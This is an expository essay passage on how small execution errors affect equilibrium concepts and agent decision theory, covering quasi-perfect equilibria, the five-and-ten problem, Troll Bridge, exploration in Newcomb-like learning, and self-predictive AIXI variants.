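Blume and Meier propose a compromise that they call *perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*. A player allows for her own later slips, but treats them as infinitely less likely than slips by the others. The definition uses two error rates, x for the player's own later moves and y for other players' moves. They hold y fixed while x shrinks to zero, and only then let y shrink to zero.

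The order in which x and y shrink matters in the first game, where keeping the decision is worth 1 − x and handing it over is worth 1 − y. Suppose y is fixed at 1/100. Keeping the decision is better when x is 1/1,000 or 1/10,000, and it remains better in the limit as x goes to zero. The same is true if we then fix y at 1/1,000 and shrink x again. If we instead fix x and shrink y first, y eventually falls below x, and handing over the decision is better.

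In the second game, only she can slip. Waiting is worth 1 − x, which is less than 1 for every positive x, so she takes the sure 1. Setting x to zero would bring back the tie. Blume and Meier avoid this by finding the best choice while x is still positive and then taking the limit as x goes to zero.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | May hand over the decision | Takes 1 immediately |
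| Quasi-perfect | Keeps the decision | May pass up the sure 1 |
| Perfect quasi-perfect | Keeps the decision | Takes 1 immediately |

Blume and Meier prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium if the players remember what they knew and did. It is always quasi-perfect but need not be perfect. In the voting game, for example, both players vote for themselves, because each treats the other's errors as infinitely more likely than her own. In some games no set of strategies is both perfect and quasi-perfect, so no definition could combine the two completely.

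The two players still have opposite views about who is more likely to slip, so the compromise keeps the oddest feature of quasi-perfect equilibrium. Blume and Meier suggest this could be useful for modelling groups whose members share an identity and see one another differently from outsiders. They say they want to clarify the theory rather than change how economists apply it.

For an agent with a known error rate, the compromise only breaks ties. Suppose the immediate payoff in the second game is 0.99 instead of 1. As x shrinks, waiting becomes worth more than 0.99, so the player waits. But if she actually slips 2 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 0.98, and she should take the sure payoff. Perfect equilibrium leads to the same mistake.

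### Errors that are small but real

These definitions agree in almost all games. Earlier work showed that perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs, and *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) extends this result to quasi-perfect equilibrium. Blume and Meier's first game is an exception because a good decision is worth exactly 1 whoever makes it. Under every definition, the first player would keep the decision if a good decision by the second player were worth 0.99 to her, and hand it over if it were worth 1.01.

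Exact ties are more common in practice than this result may suggest, because a win often counts the same however it is achieved. But real errors matter even without a tie, especially over a long plan.

Suppose a plan takes fifty moves, pays 100 if all of them go right, and pays nothing otherwise. If the player has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each move, the plan succeeds with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951. It is worth about 95.1 on average, so she should prefer a sure 96. If she assumed that she would make no mistakes, she would value the plan at 100 and turn down the 96. At this error rate, she should prefer the plan only if it takes forty moves or fewer.

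This comparison depends on how her errors are spread across days and how many points each one loses her, as well as on the average error rate. Suppose that, like the tired agent described earlier, she errs at one move in a hundred on one day in ten and never on the others. If she can't tell beforehand which kind of day it will be, a fifty-move plan carried out within one day succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.9605. The plan is then worth about 96.05 points, slightly more than the sure 96. If each error lost her only 1 point instead of the whole 100, the plan would be worth 99.95.

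A player can sometimes safely ignore her own slips. If two plans each take fifty moves and are worth 100 and 96, both have a 0.951 chance of success, so the first is still better. Her error rate can change her choice when one option exposes her to more slips, or when a slip does more harm under one of them. She may then do better to choose a shorter plan or leave a move to someone who makes fewer errors.

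### A machine that expects only its opponent to err

People who build game-playing programs want strategies that profit from an opponent's mistakes, and a Nash equilibrium may not provide this. Farina's lecture notes give the example of a game in which the first player can either end the game with no money changing hands or offer the second player $1,000 if he can guess whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. She should end the game, so a Nash equilibrium allows him to plan either guess. A program that followed such an equilibrium might guess that the card is the ace of spades. If its opponent mistakenly made the offer, that guess would win $19 on average, compared with $981 for guessing that it is not.

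Libratus, the program that beat leading professionals at a form of poker in January 2017, used a Nash equilibrium strategy. According to *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017), such a strategy can give back everything it gained from an opponent's big mistake.

*Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) therefore proposes a *one-sided* quasi-perfect equilibrium for a machine that makes no mistakes and an opponent who does. In an ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium, the machine ignores its own possible mistakes but its opponent still allows for them, whereas in the one-sided version the opponent ignores them too.

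Programs also calculate the two kinds of equilibrium differently. To find a perfect equilibrium, a program can require each move to have at least some small probability ε. The more often a player keeps the decision in Blume and Meier's first game, the more often she then chooses badly. To find a quasi-perfect equilibrium, the program instead sets minimum probabilities for *sequences* of a player's moves: ε for one move, ε² for two in a row, and so on. The minimum probability that she keeps the decision and then chooses badly is now ε², however often she keeps it. Keeping it more often therefore adds no risk of error, so she ignores her own later slips when deciding whether to keep it.

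The minimum probability of a sequence has to shrink as the sequence gets longer. Farina and Sandholm give an example in which a player can take 2 immediately, and every other first move leads to less. If every longer sequence must have the same minimum probability ε, she gives each of them exactly ε. So if she fails to take the 2 by mistake, she may then choose between getting 1 and losing 2 with equal probability.

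The one-sided version sets minimums only for the opponent, which makes the calculation easier. Farina and Sandholm tested it on five standard benchmark games and the end of a poker hand from the Libratus match. It was up to about five times as fast as the ordinary quasi-perfect calculation. For the poker hand, only the one-sided method found strategies for both players. The ordinary quasi-perfect calculation failed for one player, and the perfect equilibrium calculation failed for both.

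Farina and Sandholm also tested the strategies against imperfect opponents taken from successive stages of a program's training. The one-sided strategies usually won more than ordinary Nash strategies, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show the one-sided strategies would do much better against people. They don't test the assumption that the machine never errs. That assumption seems reasonable for a program that looks up its next move in a table, but less so for the language models that lost track of a running total, or for a person who follows the program's advice and sometimes clicks the wrong button.

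Farina and Sandholm restrict their proposal to *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, assuming that the machine never errs can let its opponent make an empty threat without ever having to carry it out. Suppose the machine can either end the game, which gives it 0 and its opponent 2, or let the opponent choose between 1 each and −1 each. The opponent threatens to choose −1 each, so the machine ends the game.

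Ordinary perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria exclude this threat because the machine might accidentally let the opponent move. In the one-sided version, the opponent is sure that he will never have to carry out the threat, so he loses nothing by making it. The machine gets 0, but would have got 1 if it had let him move and he had chosen sensibly.

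## What goes wrong when an agent is certain of its own act, and do small errors repair it?

In the one-sided equilibrium, an empty threat survived because everyone was sure the machine would never make the move that would test it. An agent that is certain of its own next act can mislead itself in a similar way, even without an opponent. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10.

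Suppose the agent is nevertheless certain it will take the $5. The evidential value of taking the $10 is then 0/0, as is the value of taking both boxes for an agent certain it will take only one. The agent can therefore assign any value to taking the $10, even $0, without contradicting its other beliefs. If it assigns $0, it takes the $5, as it expected. Because it never takes the $10, it never learns that this value was wrong.

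The entry *5 and 10* on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared, gives a simpler version. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows that it always takes the larger amount. It supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and so takes the $5.

Certainty alone doesn't cause the bad choice. Most people are certain that they would take the $10. If they imagine taking the $5, they might also imagine something absurd, such as having gone blind, but this does no harm because they still take the $10. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can hold an equally absurd belief about taking the $10, and that belief keeps it from changing its mind.

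### Proving that the $10 is worthless

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that becomes certain, by valid reasoning, that it will take $5 when it could take $10. The program has access to its own source code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whatever it takes. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

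In the program's logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true of any agent that doesn't take the $10.

The argument also needs *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a standard system of proof, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and any statement P. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

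□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself.

Now let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is larger than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
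4. So if P is provable, P is true.

The program can go through these four steps itself because it has all the source code, so P is provable by Löb's theorem. The program finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The program rejects the $10 because it can prove that the $10 is worthless, and the proof works only because the program rejects it.

We could instead have the program search for any proofs about what each act leads to, starting with the shortest. It then takes the $10, because it can easily prove that doing so pays $10. But if we make its surroundings harder to predict without changing the payoffs, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the program may find the spurious one first. Limits on computing power don't obviously help either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*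 (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed.

### The chicken rule and exploration

One repair is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. Under the *chicken rule*, an agent that proves it won't do something immediately does it. If the agent proved that it won't take the $10, it would take the $10, so its logic would have proved something false.

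The chicken rule blocks the argument at step 2. To show that a proof of P would make it take the $5, the agent now has to show that the rule won't make it take the $10 first. The rule could do that if the agent's logic contained a contradiction, because everything follows from a contradiction, including "I won't take the $10". So the agent would have to prove its own logic consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

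After *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) posed the problem on LessWrong, a reader called Shmi objected that an agent can't act against its own algorithm, and that if it works out that it takes the $10, it should stop there. Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent doesn't know in advance what it will find when it examines itself, so it needs a response to every possible finding. If it responds to "I take the $5" by taking the $10, that finding can never be correct.

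Some agents may not need an explicit rule. A reply to Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) points out that it is unnecessary in some idealised settings, such as when the agent can consult an oracle that determines whether any given program will ever stop. According to *musings on exploration*, agents that choose by looking for proofs already have an implicit version of the rule. If such an agent could prove that it won't do an act, it could also prove that the act has very good results, and would then do the act.

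The other repair is exploration, in which the agent does each act at random with some small probability. Suppose it intends to take the $5 but takes the $10 with probability e. The probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10 is also e, so

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = e / e = 1.

Every act now has a probability above zero, so every conditional probability given an act is well defined. The agent can also learn the right values from experience. If e is 0.01 and the agent faces the same choice 500 times, it has about a 0.7 per cent chance of never taking the $10, and taking it once shows that it isn't worthless.

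Demski connects these repairs in a forum post, *Troll Bridge*. An agent can do an act when it proves that it won't, when it gives the act probability zero, when it gives the act a probability below some small threshold, or at random with a small probability. Each rule is close to the one before it, so exploration, the last rule, is in effect a chicken rule that takes its randomness from outside.

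The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and fail to apply what it learned to its ordinary choices. Exploration will also sometimes lead it to do something irreversible, such as switching itself off. The agent could explore less and less often, but if it explores independently at step n with probability 1/n, it will never stop exploring. If the probability is 1/n² instead, it will explore fewer than two times in total, on average.

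For some agents, even a slow decline in exploration is risky. A *logical inductor* uses something like a betting market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* explains that the agent isn't guaranteed to keep exploring forever if the market gets feedback on whether it explored only after a long delay.

### Is a grain of doubt enough?

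Demski and Garrabrant argue that the five-and-ten problem can arise even for real agents, which can never be quite sure that their hardware will work. An agent that is only 95 per cent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake about the case in which it does. Its doubt is about which problem it faces and doesn't affect what it expects to do in that problem.

On LessWrong, a reader called Gurkenglas proposed that the agent should always leave itself a tiny chance ε of taking the other bill. Suppose it finds a proof that the $10 is worth nothing and takes the $5 with probability 1 − ε. According to the proof, it should expect 5 × (1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε. But it actually gets

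5 × (1 − ε) + 10 × ε = 5 + 5ε.

The proof would then lead to a false conclusion, so it would no longer be self-fulfilling. Garrabrant replied that this adds a little exploration, not just a little uncertainty, because the agent actually takes the $10 with probability ε. He said things would be worse if the agent were only uncertain and never took the $10, because its uncertainty would be unjustified.

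Gurkenglas then explained that ε was meant to be infinitesimal, so that the agent never takes the $10 but can still divide by ε. Garrabrant thought this amounts to giving the agent a private source of randomness and a promise that the randomness affects nothing else in the world. With that promise, the agent can work out what each act would cause, which is what causal decision theory needs. Jeffrey's test of ratifiability also relied on slips that give no evidence about anything else.

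### When only a damaged agent would do otherwise

Natural errors often have no such guarantee. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, you almost always take the left path. A cosmic ray could damage your circuits and make you go right, but you would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. They say you have gone wrong if this is your reason for always going left.

The example comes from *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answers a correspondent's questions. In his version, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do, after which it will need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent also knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray strikes.

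Let r be the chance of a ray strike. The probability that a ray has struck, given that the agent takes the $100, is r/r = 1. So the evidential value of taking the $100 is 100 − 1,000 = −$900, and the agent takes the $1. The chance of a slip makes the conditional probability well defined, but the answer is useless.

If the agent instead normally takes the $100, it would take the $1 only if a ray struck it. Taking the $1 is then worth 1 − 1,000 = −$999, so it prefers the $100. The agent prefers whichever act it normally performs, because the other is a sign of brain damage. The same two stable outcomes were possible when the agent was certain of its act, so this kind of error doesn't fix the problem.

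Exploration can help here, because a coin toss isn't a sign of damage. Suppose that the agent normally takes the $1 but also explores with probability e. Ignoring the tiny chance of both events at once, the probability that a ray has struck, given that it takes the $100, falls to

r / (r + e).

If r is one in a billion and e is one in a thousand, this probability is about one in a million, so taking the $100 is worth about $99.999. If e were as small as r, taking the $100 would be worth −$400. The agent prefers the $100 only if exploration is more than nine times as common as cosmic rays. The cosmic ray objection therefore applies to natural errors, and designers can answer it by building in harmless errors that are much more common.

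An agent that uses causal expected value doesn't need small errors to make it take the $100. Its choice can't cause a cosmic ray to strike, so it subtracts only r × $1,000, or a ten-thousandth of a cent, from the value of the $100 and takes it. As Soares points out, this agent takes the $100 even when no ray strikes, so nobody can put it in a situation where it does so only when one strikes.

Readers of *Troll Bridge* argued about a similar case in chess. Suppose you can force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You might reason that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so you shouldn't make the move. Demski thinks this reasoning is backwards, because you need to work out where a move leads before you can call it foolish.

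One reader replied that if your skill varies from day to day, a foolish move now is evidence that you will play badly later. Demski accepted this, and it fits what we saw about errors that cluster. He still rejected the circular version, in which the move looks foolish only because you expect to play badly after it, and you expect to play badly only because the move looks foolish. This seems right, because a player who has blundered should take it as evidence about her form today, but merely considering a move gives her no such evidence.

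### Is doubt needed at all?

Soares thinks an agent can choose well even if it is certain of its own act. Any deterministic agent has to consider several acts but will perform only one, so it always has to imagine things that can't happen. For him, the question is which impossible situations it should imagine.

The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* led to a dispute about whether an agent that is certain of its own act can still reason about alternatives. A reader argued that someone who knows exactly what a noughts-and-crosses program will do can still ask what would happen if it made a different move, and that the same is true of one's own acts. The reply was that an agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would reach a contradiction if it supposed that the program moved differently, and anything follows from a contradiction, so counterfactual reasoning requires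 some uncertainty.

The reader is surely right about the program, but we reach that answer from outside it, by imagining that we change its move and leave everything else alone. Demski and Garrabrant think this makes such problems look easier than they are, because someone who describes a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. The agent has to find that division from the inside, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know of a general method for doing so. Random errors are an attractive substitute for such a method because the agent can observe their results without finding the division.

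### Slips that others treat as slips

An agent that acts at random may not learn from the result what would happen if it did the same thing on purpose. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, you are applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone sometimes explores at random. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read your source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it.

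If you steal only when you happen to explore, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable. But if you then decide to steal whenever you can, the interviewer will see that you are a thief and won't hire you. What you learned by exploring is well-defined and accurate for accidental theft, but you needed to know what happens when you steal deliberately.

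This problem arises whenever other people respond to what the agent means to do and not just to what it does, whether the errors are natural or built in. A guard who absent-mindedly walks out with a visitor's umbrella will also find that people are forgiving, but would be wrong to conclude that they don't mind theft.

Garrabrant raised a related case in his exchange with Gurkenglas. You and a twin with the same source code each face a five-and-ten problem, and if you take different bills, you both get nothing. He argued that you could prove by Löb's theorem that your twin takes the $5, and so conclude that the $10 is worthless to you. Leaving yourself a small chance of taking the $10 doesn't block this proof, because the proof is about your twin's action. Gurkenglas answered that the twin has a small chance of acting differently too, so you can't prove what your twin will do.

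But even without proofs, exploration doesn't solve the twins' problem. Suppose both intend to take the $5 and each independently explores 1 per cent of the time. When you take the $10, your twin matches you only 1 per cent of the time, so you get $10 × 0.01, or 10 cents, on average. When you take the $5, you get $5 × 0.99 = $4.95 on average. You learn from experience that the $10 is a bad choice, even though if you decided to take it, your twin would too, and you would both get about $10. If the twins' random acts were perfectly correlated, as van Fraassen's prisoners' slips nearly were, you would get the full $10 whenever you explored.

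### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, an outcome worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Demski credits the results in the post to Sam Eisenstat. An earlier version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. One act is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other act is worth 5.

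Suppose an agent maximises evidential expected value but follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll counts this as a dumb reason to cross. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, it is certain of this and prefers to wade through the stream. It would then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it wades through the stream.

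The agent doesn't weigh the small risk that its logic is faulty against the benefit of crossing. Even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, it would still be certain that crossing would cause one and would refuse to cross. Yet it could cross safely if it crossed because crossing is a good idea.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts random crossings as dumb. The agent can reason in the same way, but with two dumb reasons for crossing instead of one. A logical inductor that explores may cross for a long time, getting 10 each time, before it notices the proof and stops.

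Demski calls the result a catch-22. Spurious proofs can make an agent take the $5 unless it uses the chicken rule or something like it, but using such a rule leaves it open to the proof about the bridge. He isn't sure whether someone will find another way to block spurious proofs, or whether Troll Bridge is just too hard and agents will always be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

Readers disagreed about whether the agent makes a mistake. One argued that it reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is, because its logic would have to be inconsistent if it ever crossed. Another thought that this inference is right for a bystander who sees the agent step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it decides. The second view seems better, at least for an agent that can weigh risks. Crossing would be a sign of malfunction only because the agent chooses not to cross, so this can't also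 be its reason for that choice.

Demski doesn't think that the puzzle applies to ordinary learning programs, which don't try to prove things about themselves. For them, the result depends on how they start. Suppose that such a program explores its way across the bridge 1 per cent of the time. If it otherwise always wades, every crossing it makes is a random one that ends in an explosion, so it learns that crossing is worth −10. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses on purpose 98 times for each random crossing, and the average value of a crossing is

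(98 × 10 − 1 × 10) / 99 ≈ 9.8.

Demski finds this case less interesting, because there is nothing wrong with avoiding something that has hurt you every time you tried it. But it may be the more useful case for an agent that slips, since the agent doesn't need to know its own source code or prove anything. A rope bridge can be safe to cross carefully but dangerous to wander onto by mistake. Someone who has only wandered onto it by mistake has good evidence about the bridge, but not about what would happen if they crossed it carefully.

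### What learning agents settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learning programs whose rewards depend on their policies as well as their acts. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car choose at random each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. But if the makers sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people may learn that they can cut in front of these cars.

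Bell and colleagues study programs that estimate how much reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The programs also explore, less and less often but without ever stopping. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it prescribes is at least as good as any other act, given that the agent follows that policy.

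In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent's policy. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. On average, taking one box pays 10p and taking both pays 5 + 10p. The average reward for the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10.

A program that learns from its acts won't keep taking one box. Suppose that it takes one box 99 per cent of the time and explores the rest of the time by taking both. It gets 9.9 on average when it takes one box and 14.9 when it takes both, so it switches to taking both. It now takes one box only 1 per cent of the time (p = 0.01), and it gets 5.1 on average when it takes both and 0.1 when it takes one. Further exploration keeps showing that taking both gives more, so the program doesn't switch back, even though its average reward has fallen from 9.95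 to 5.05.

If the program never explored, it could keep taking one box forever. Bell and colleagues show that a program that doesn't explore forever need only settle on a policy whose own acts are equally good, which is true of any policy that always chooses the same act. So the random acts that saved the agent in the five-and-ten problem hurt it in Newcomb's problem. The $10 bill is worth $10 whatever the agent's policy is, but taking the second box at random pays well only because the agent almost never takes it.

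Some programs never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death has predicted your policy and will wait for you in either Damascus or Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city with equal probability. But a program that always favours one act and occasionally explores can't do this. Whichever city it favours, the other is safer, so it keeps switching.

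Bell and colleagues also tested programs whose choices change more gradually, giving acts with similar estimates similar probabilities. In a version where going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. These programs reliably learned that policy if the randomness in their choices decreased slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a three-act problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with equal probability, and proved that these programs almost surely never settle on it. When a program gets close to equal probabilities, what it learns moves it away again.

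When a program's policy doesn't settle, how often it performs each act may not settle either. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1, programs that explored 1 per cent of the time kept switching from one favourite move to another, and each cycle lasted longer than the last. The researchers believe these programs never settle, but they haven't proved it.

Bell and colleagues' results are about exploration that designers build in, and their theorem on ratifiable policies assumes that this exploration gradually fades. Accidental slips may never fade. But the figures for Newcomb's problem would be the same if a loose wire made the program take both boxes 1 per cent of the time, because a program that learns only from its actions and their rewards has no information about what caused those actions.

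If the program instead credits the reward to the action it intended, it learns to take one box. Counting occasional slips, intending to take one box earns 9.95 on average, while intending to take both earns 5.05. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on agents that learn the value of whole policies this way and generally settle on the one with the highest evidential expected value. But such a program can't learn a policy's value from slips. To learn what a policy of taking both boxes is worth, it has to adopt that policy long enough for the predictor to expect it.

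## How can a learning agent model its own unreliable behaviour?

The programs that learned to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem kept a running estimate of what each act paid, but did not predict what they would do next. A more capable learner predicts the future and plans around its predictions. If it sometimes makes execution errors, it also needs to predict its own behaviour.

The best-known theoretical model of such a learner leaves its own behaviour out. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that has to learn about its surroundings from scratch. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, called it the gold standard for decisions in unknown environments. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives the simpler ones more weight. Each candidate environment is a rule that gives

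P(next observation | history so far, next act).

After each observation, AIXI gives more weight to the environments that made the observation likely. It then finds the plan with the highest expected reward over the whole future and performs its first action.

This rule uses the agent's next act only as a condition, so AIXI has probabilities for what it will observe if it does each act, but none for the acts themselves. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) applies Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction to AIXI.

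Wyeth gives an example from Samuel Alexander in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose the reward is 10 for cleaning a room and −50 for breaking a pipe, and the radiation makes the robot break a pipe on 30 per cent of its visits. A visit is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 on average, so the robot should stay out. But if it reasons like AIXI, it plans not to break any pipes and assumes it will follow that plan. It therefore values the next visit at 10 and goes back in, however many pipes it has already broken.

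Wyeth and Hutter had earlier designed a patch, now called hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recomputes which actions it chose in the past and treats any interference with them as part of the environment. It can then learn that choosing to clean this room leads to a broken pipe 30 per cent of the time. The program that learned to take one box did something similar by crediting rewards to the action it intended. Such an agent can be certain of its actions, but only because an action now means the command it issues. It is still uncertain what its arm will do, but it now treats this as uncertainty about the environment.

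### Putting the agent's acts into its model

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the agent a model that includes its own future acts. The model contains a hidden state s, which holds facts about the agent that the agent can't observe. The probability of s together with a whole history is

P(s) × the product, over all steps, of P(act | s, past) × P(observation | s, past, act).

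AIXI lacks the factor P(act | s, past). Everitt and colleagues point out that an environment that contains the agent might modify the agent's program, so that the agent does something it didn't plan.

In one approach, the model must give every act a positive probability at every step. This is because the agent couldn't condition on an act with probability zero, and so couldn't consider doing it, not because agents make execution errors. The agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the model is always slightly wrong about the agent, and the approach allows this. The agent can never be certain of its policy, but its doubt needn't be related to its error rate.

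An agent with this kind of model can treat its acts as evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that conditions only on its next act from one that conditions on its whole future policy. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent may meet a kitten later, and it can pay a doctor now to test for the parasite and remove it. Suppose that half of people are infected, and that 80 per cent of infected people would pet a kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. If an agent is sure to meet a kitten and conditions on a policy of leaving it alone, it lowers its probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2 before any kitten has appeared. An agent that conditions only on its next act stays at 0.5 until it meets one. In Everitt and colleagues' version, where the kitten might never come, the agent that conditions on its whole policy decides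 that the doctor isn't worth the fee, while the other agent goes to the doctor.

An agent that conditions on a whole policy assumes that it will execute the policy exactly at every future step. If it has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, the probability of exact execution over a thousand steps is about 0.37, yet the agent evaluates its plans as if exact execution were certain. If the agent's lifetime is infinite, exact execution typically has probability zero, and the agent can't condition on it in the usual way. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent a fixed, finite lifetime.

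An agent that conditions on one act at a time doesn't allow for slips either. When it values an act, it still assumes that it will choose each later act as its policy prescribes. Both agents use their beliefs about their own behaviour as evidence about the world, but not to estimate how likely the plan is to go wrong. The quasi-perfect player likewise ignores her own later mistakes.

### Learning what you are likely to do

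Catt and colleagues defined an agent, Self-AIXI, that does plan with a prediction of its own behaviour. It has AIXI's list of candidate environments and a separate list of candidate policies, any of which might be the one it is following. It predicts its next act by averaging over the policies:

P(act | history) = the sum, over the policies, of (weight of the policy) × P(act | history, policy).

Each time the agent acts, it shifts weight towards the policies that made that act likely. Suppose the list has only two policies, which start with equal weight. One never errs, so a single error would rule it out, and the other errs one time in ten. After twenty correct acts, the probability of the error-prone policy is 0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 0.11, and the agent gives its next act a 0.989 chance of being correct.

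Self-AIXI estimates, for each possible act, how much reward it would get if it did that act now and then behaved as it predicts, and it picks the act with the highest estimate. This act is at least as good as the one it would have predicted, so its behaviour tends to improve, and its predictions then take the improvement into account. In the radioactive room, such an agent could learn that it often breaks pipes there, and so value the next visit at −8 and stay out.

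Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, in the sense that the expected difference between the values of their policies goes to zero if both agents start from Self-AIXI's history and share its beliefs about the environment. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's list of possible environments includes the true one and that its list of possible policies includes its own. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that it doesn't expect to behave much worse after acts it never takes than it does on its usual path. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases.

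The agent's own policy is hard to put on the list. Adding it changes the agent's predictions, which may change its choices and so give it a new policy that the list is missing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe this loop for two agents who try to predict each other in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They note that Catt and colleagues never proved that any list meets the condition. Wyeth and Meulemans and colleagues have since shown that a list can meet it, using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program consults the same device.

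The remaining assumption is harder to defend. Wyeth says that it "essentially assumes the conclusion", and gives an example that he credits to a forum user called Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another and swims very well. If it jumps into the water, though, it could also choose to sink. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 10 and drowning costs 100. If p is the agent's credence that it will swim once it is in the water, then jumping is worth

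10p − 100(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above about 0.91. An agent with a credence of 0.8 values the jump at −12 and stays where it is. It would in fact have swum, but since it never jumps, it never finds out.

AIXI avoids this problem because it plans to jump and then swim without considering whether it will keep to the plan. For the same reason, it goes back into the radioactive room. Wyeth thinks there are inherent trade-offs here. An important difference between the two cases is that the robot's doubts about itself would be correct, while the swimmer's are mistaken. The swimmer would be right to stay on the shore if it really had a 20 per cent chance of getting cramp, but it can't find out whether its doubt is correct without jumping in.

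If Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, the difference between its predictions and its actual behaviour, measured over the whole future, is expected to shrink to zero. If it never slips, its credence in the act it will take approaches 1, but stays below 1 as long as some policy that would now act differently still has weight. If it slips at one step in a hundred, its actual behaviour includes the slips, so an accurate prediction gives the intended act a probability of 0.99. The agent then becomes nearly certain of its error rate. With that error rate, independent slips and no last step, it is certain to slip eventually.

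### One model for the agent and the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine them in *embedded Bayesian agents*, which consider a list of *universes* that each specify both how the agent behaves and how the world responds. When such an agent acts, it shifts weight among whole universes, so its own action can change what it believes about the world.

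An agent's own slip can then tell it something about its surroundings. Suppose our robot gives a 10 per cent chance to universes where the room is radioactive and it errs at 30 per cent of its steps. In the others the room is clean and it errs at 1 per cent. After one error, the probability of radiation rises to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77.

But the robot makes the same inference when it considers breaking a pipe on purpose, because the model doesn't distinguish a chosen act from a slip. The same flaw led an agent to refuse $100 because it believed that only a cosmic ray would have made it take the money.

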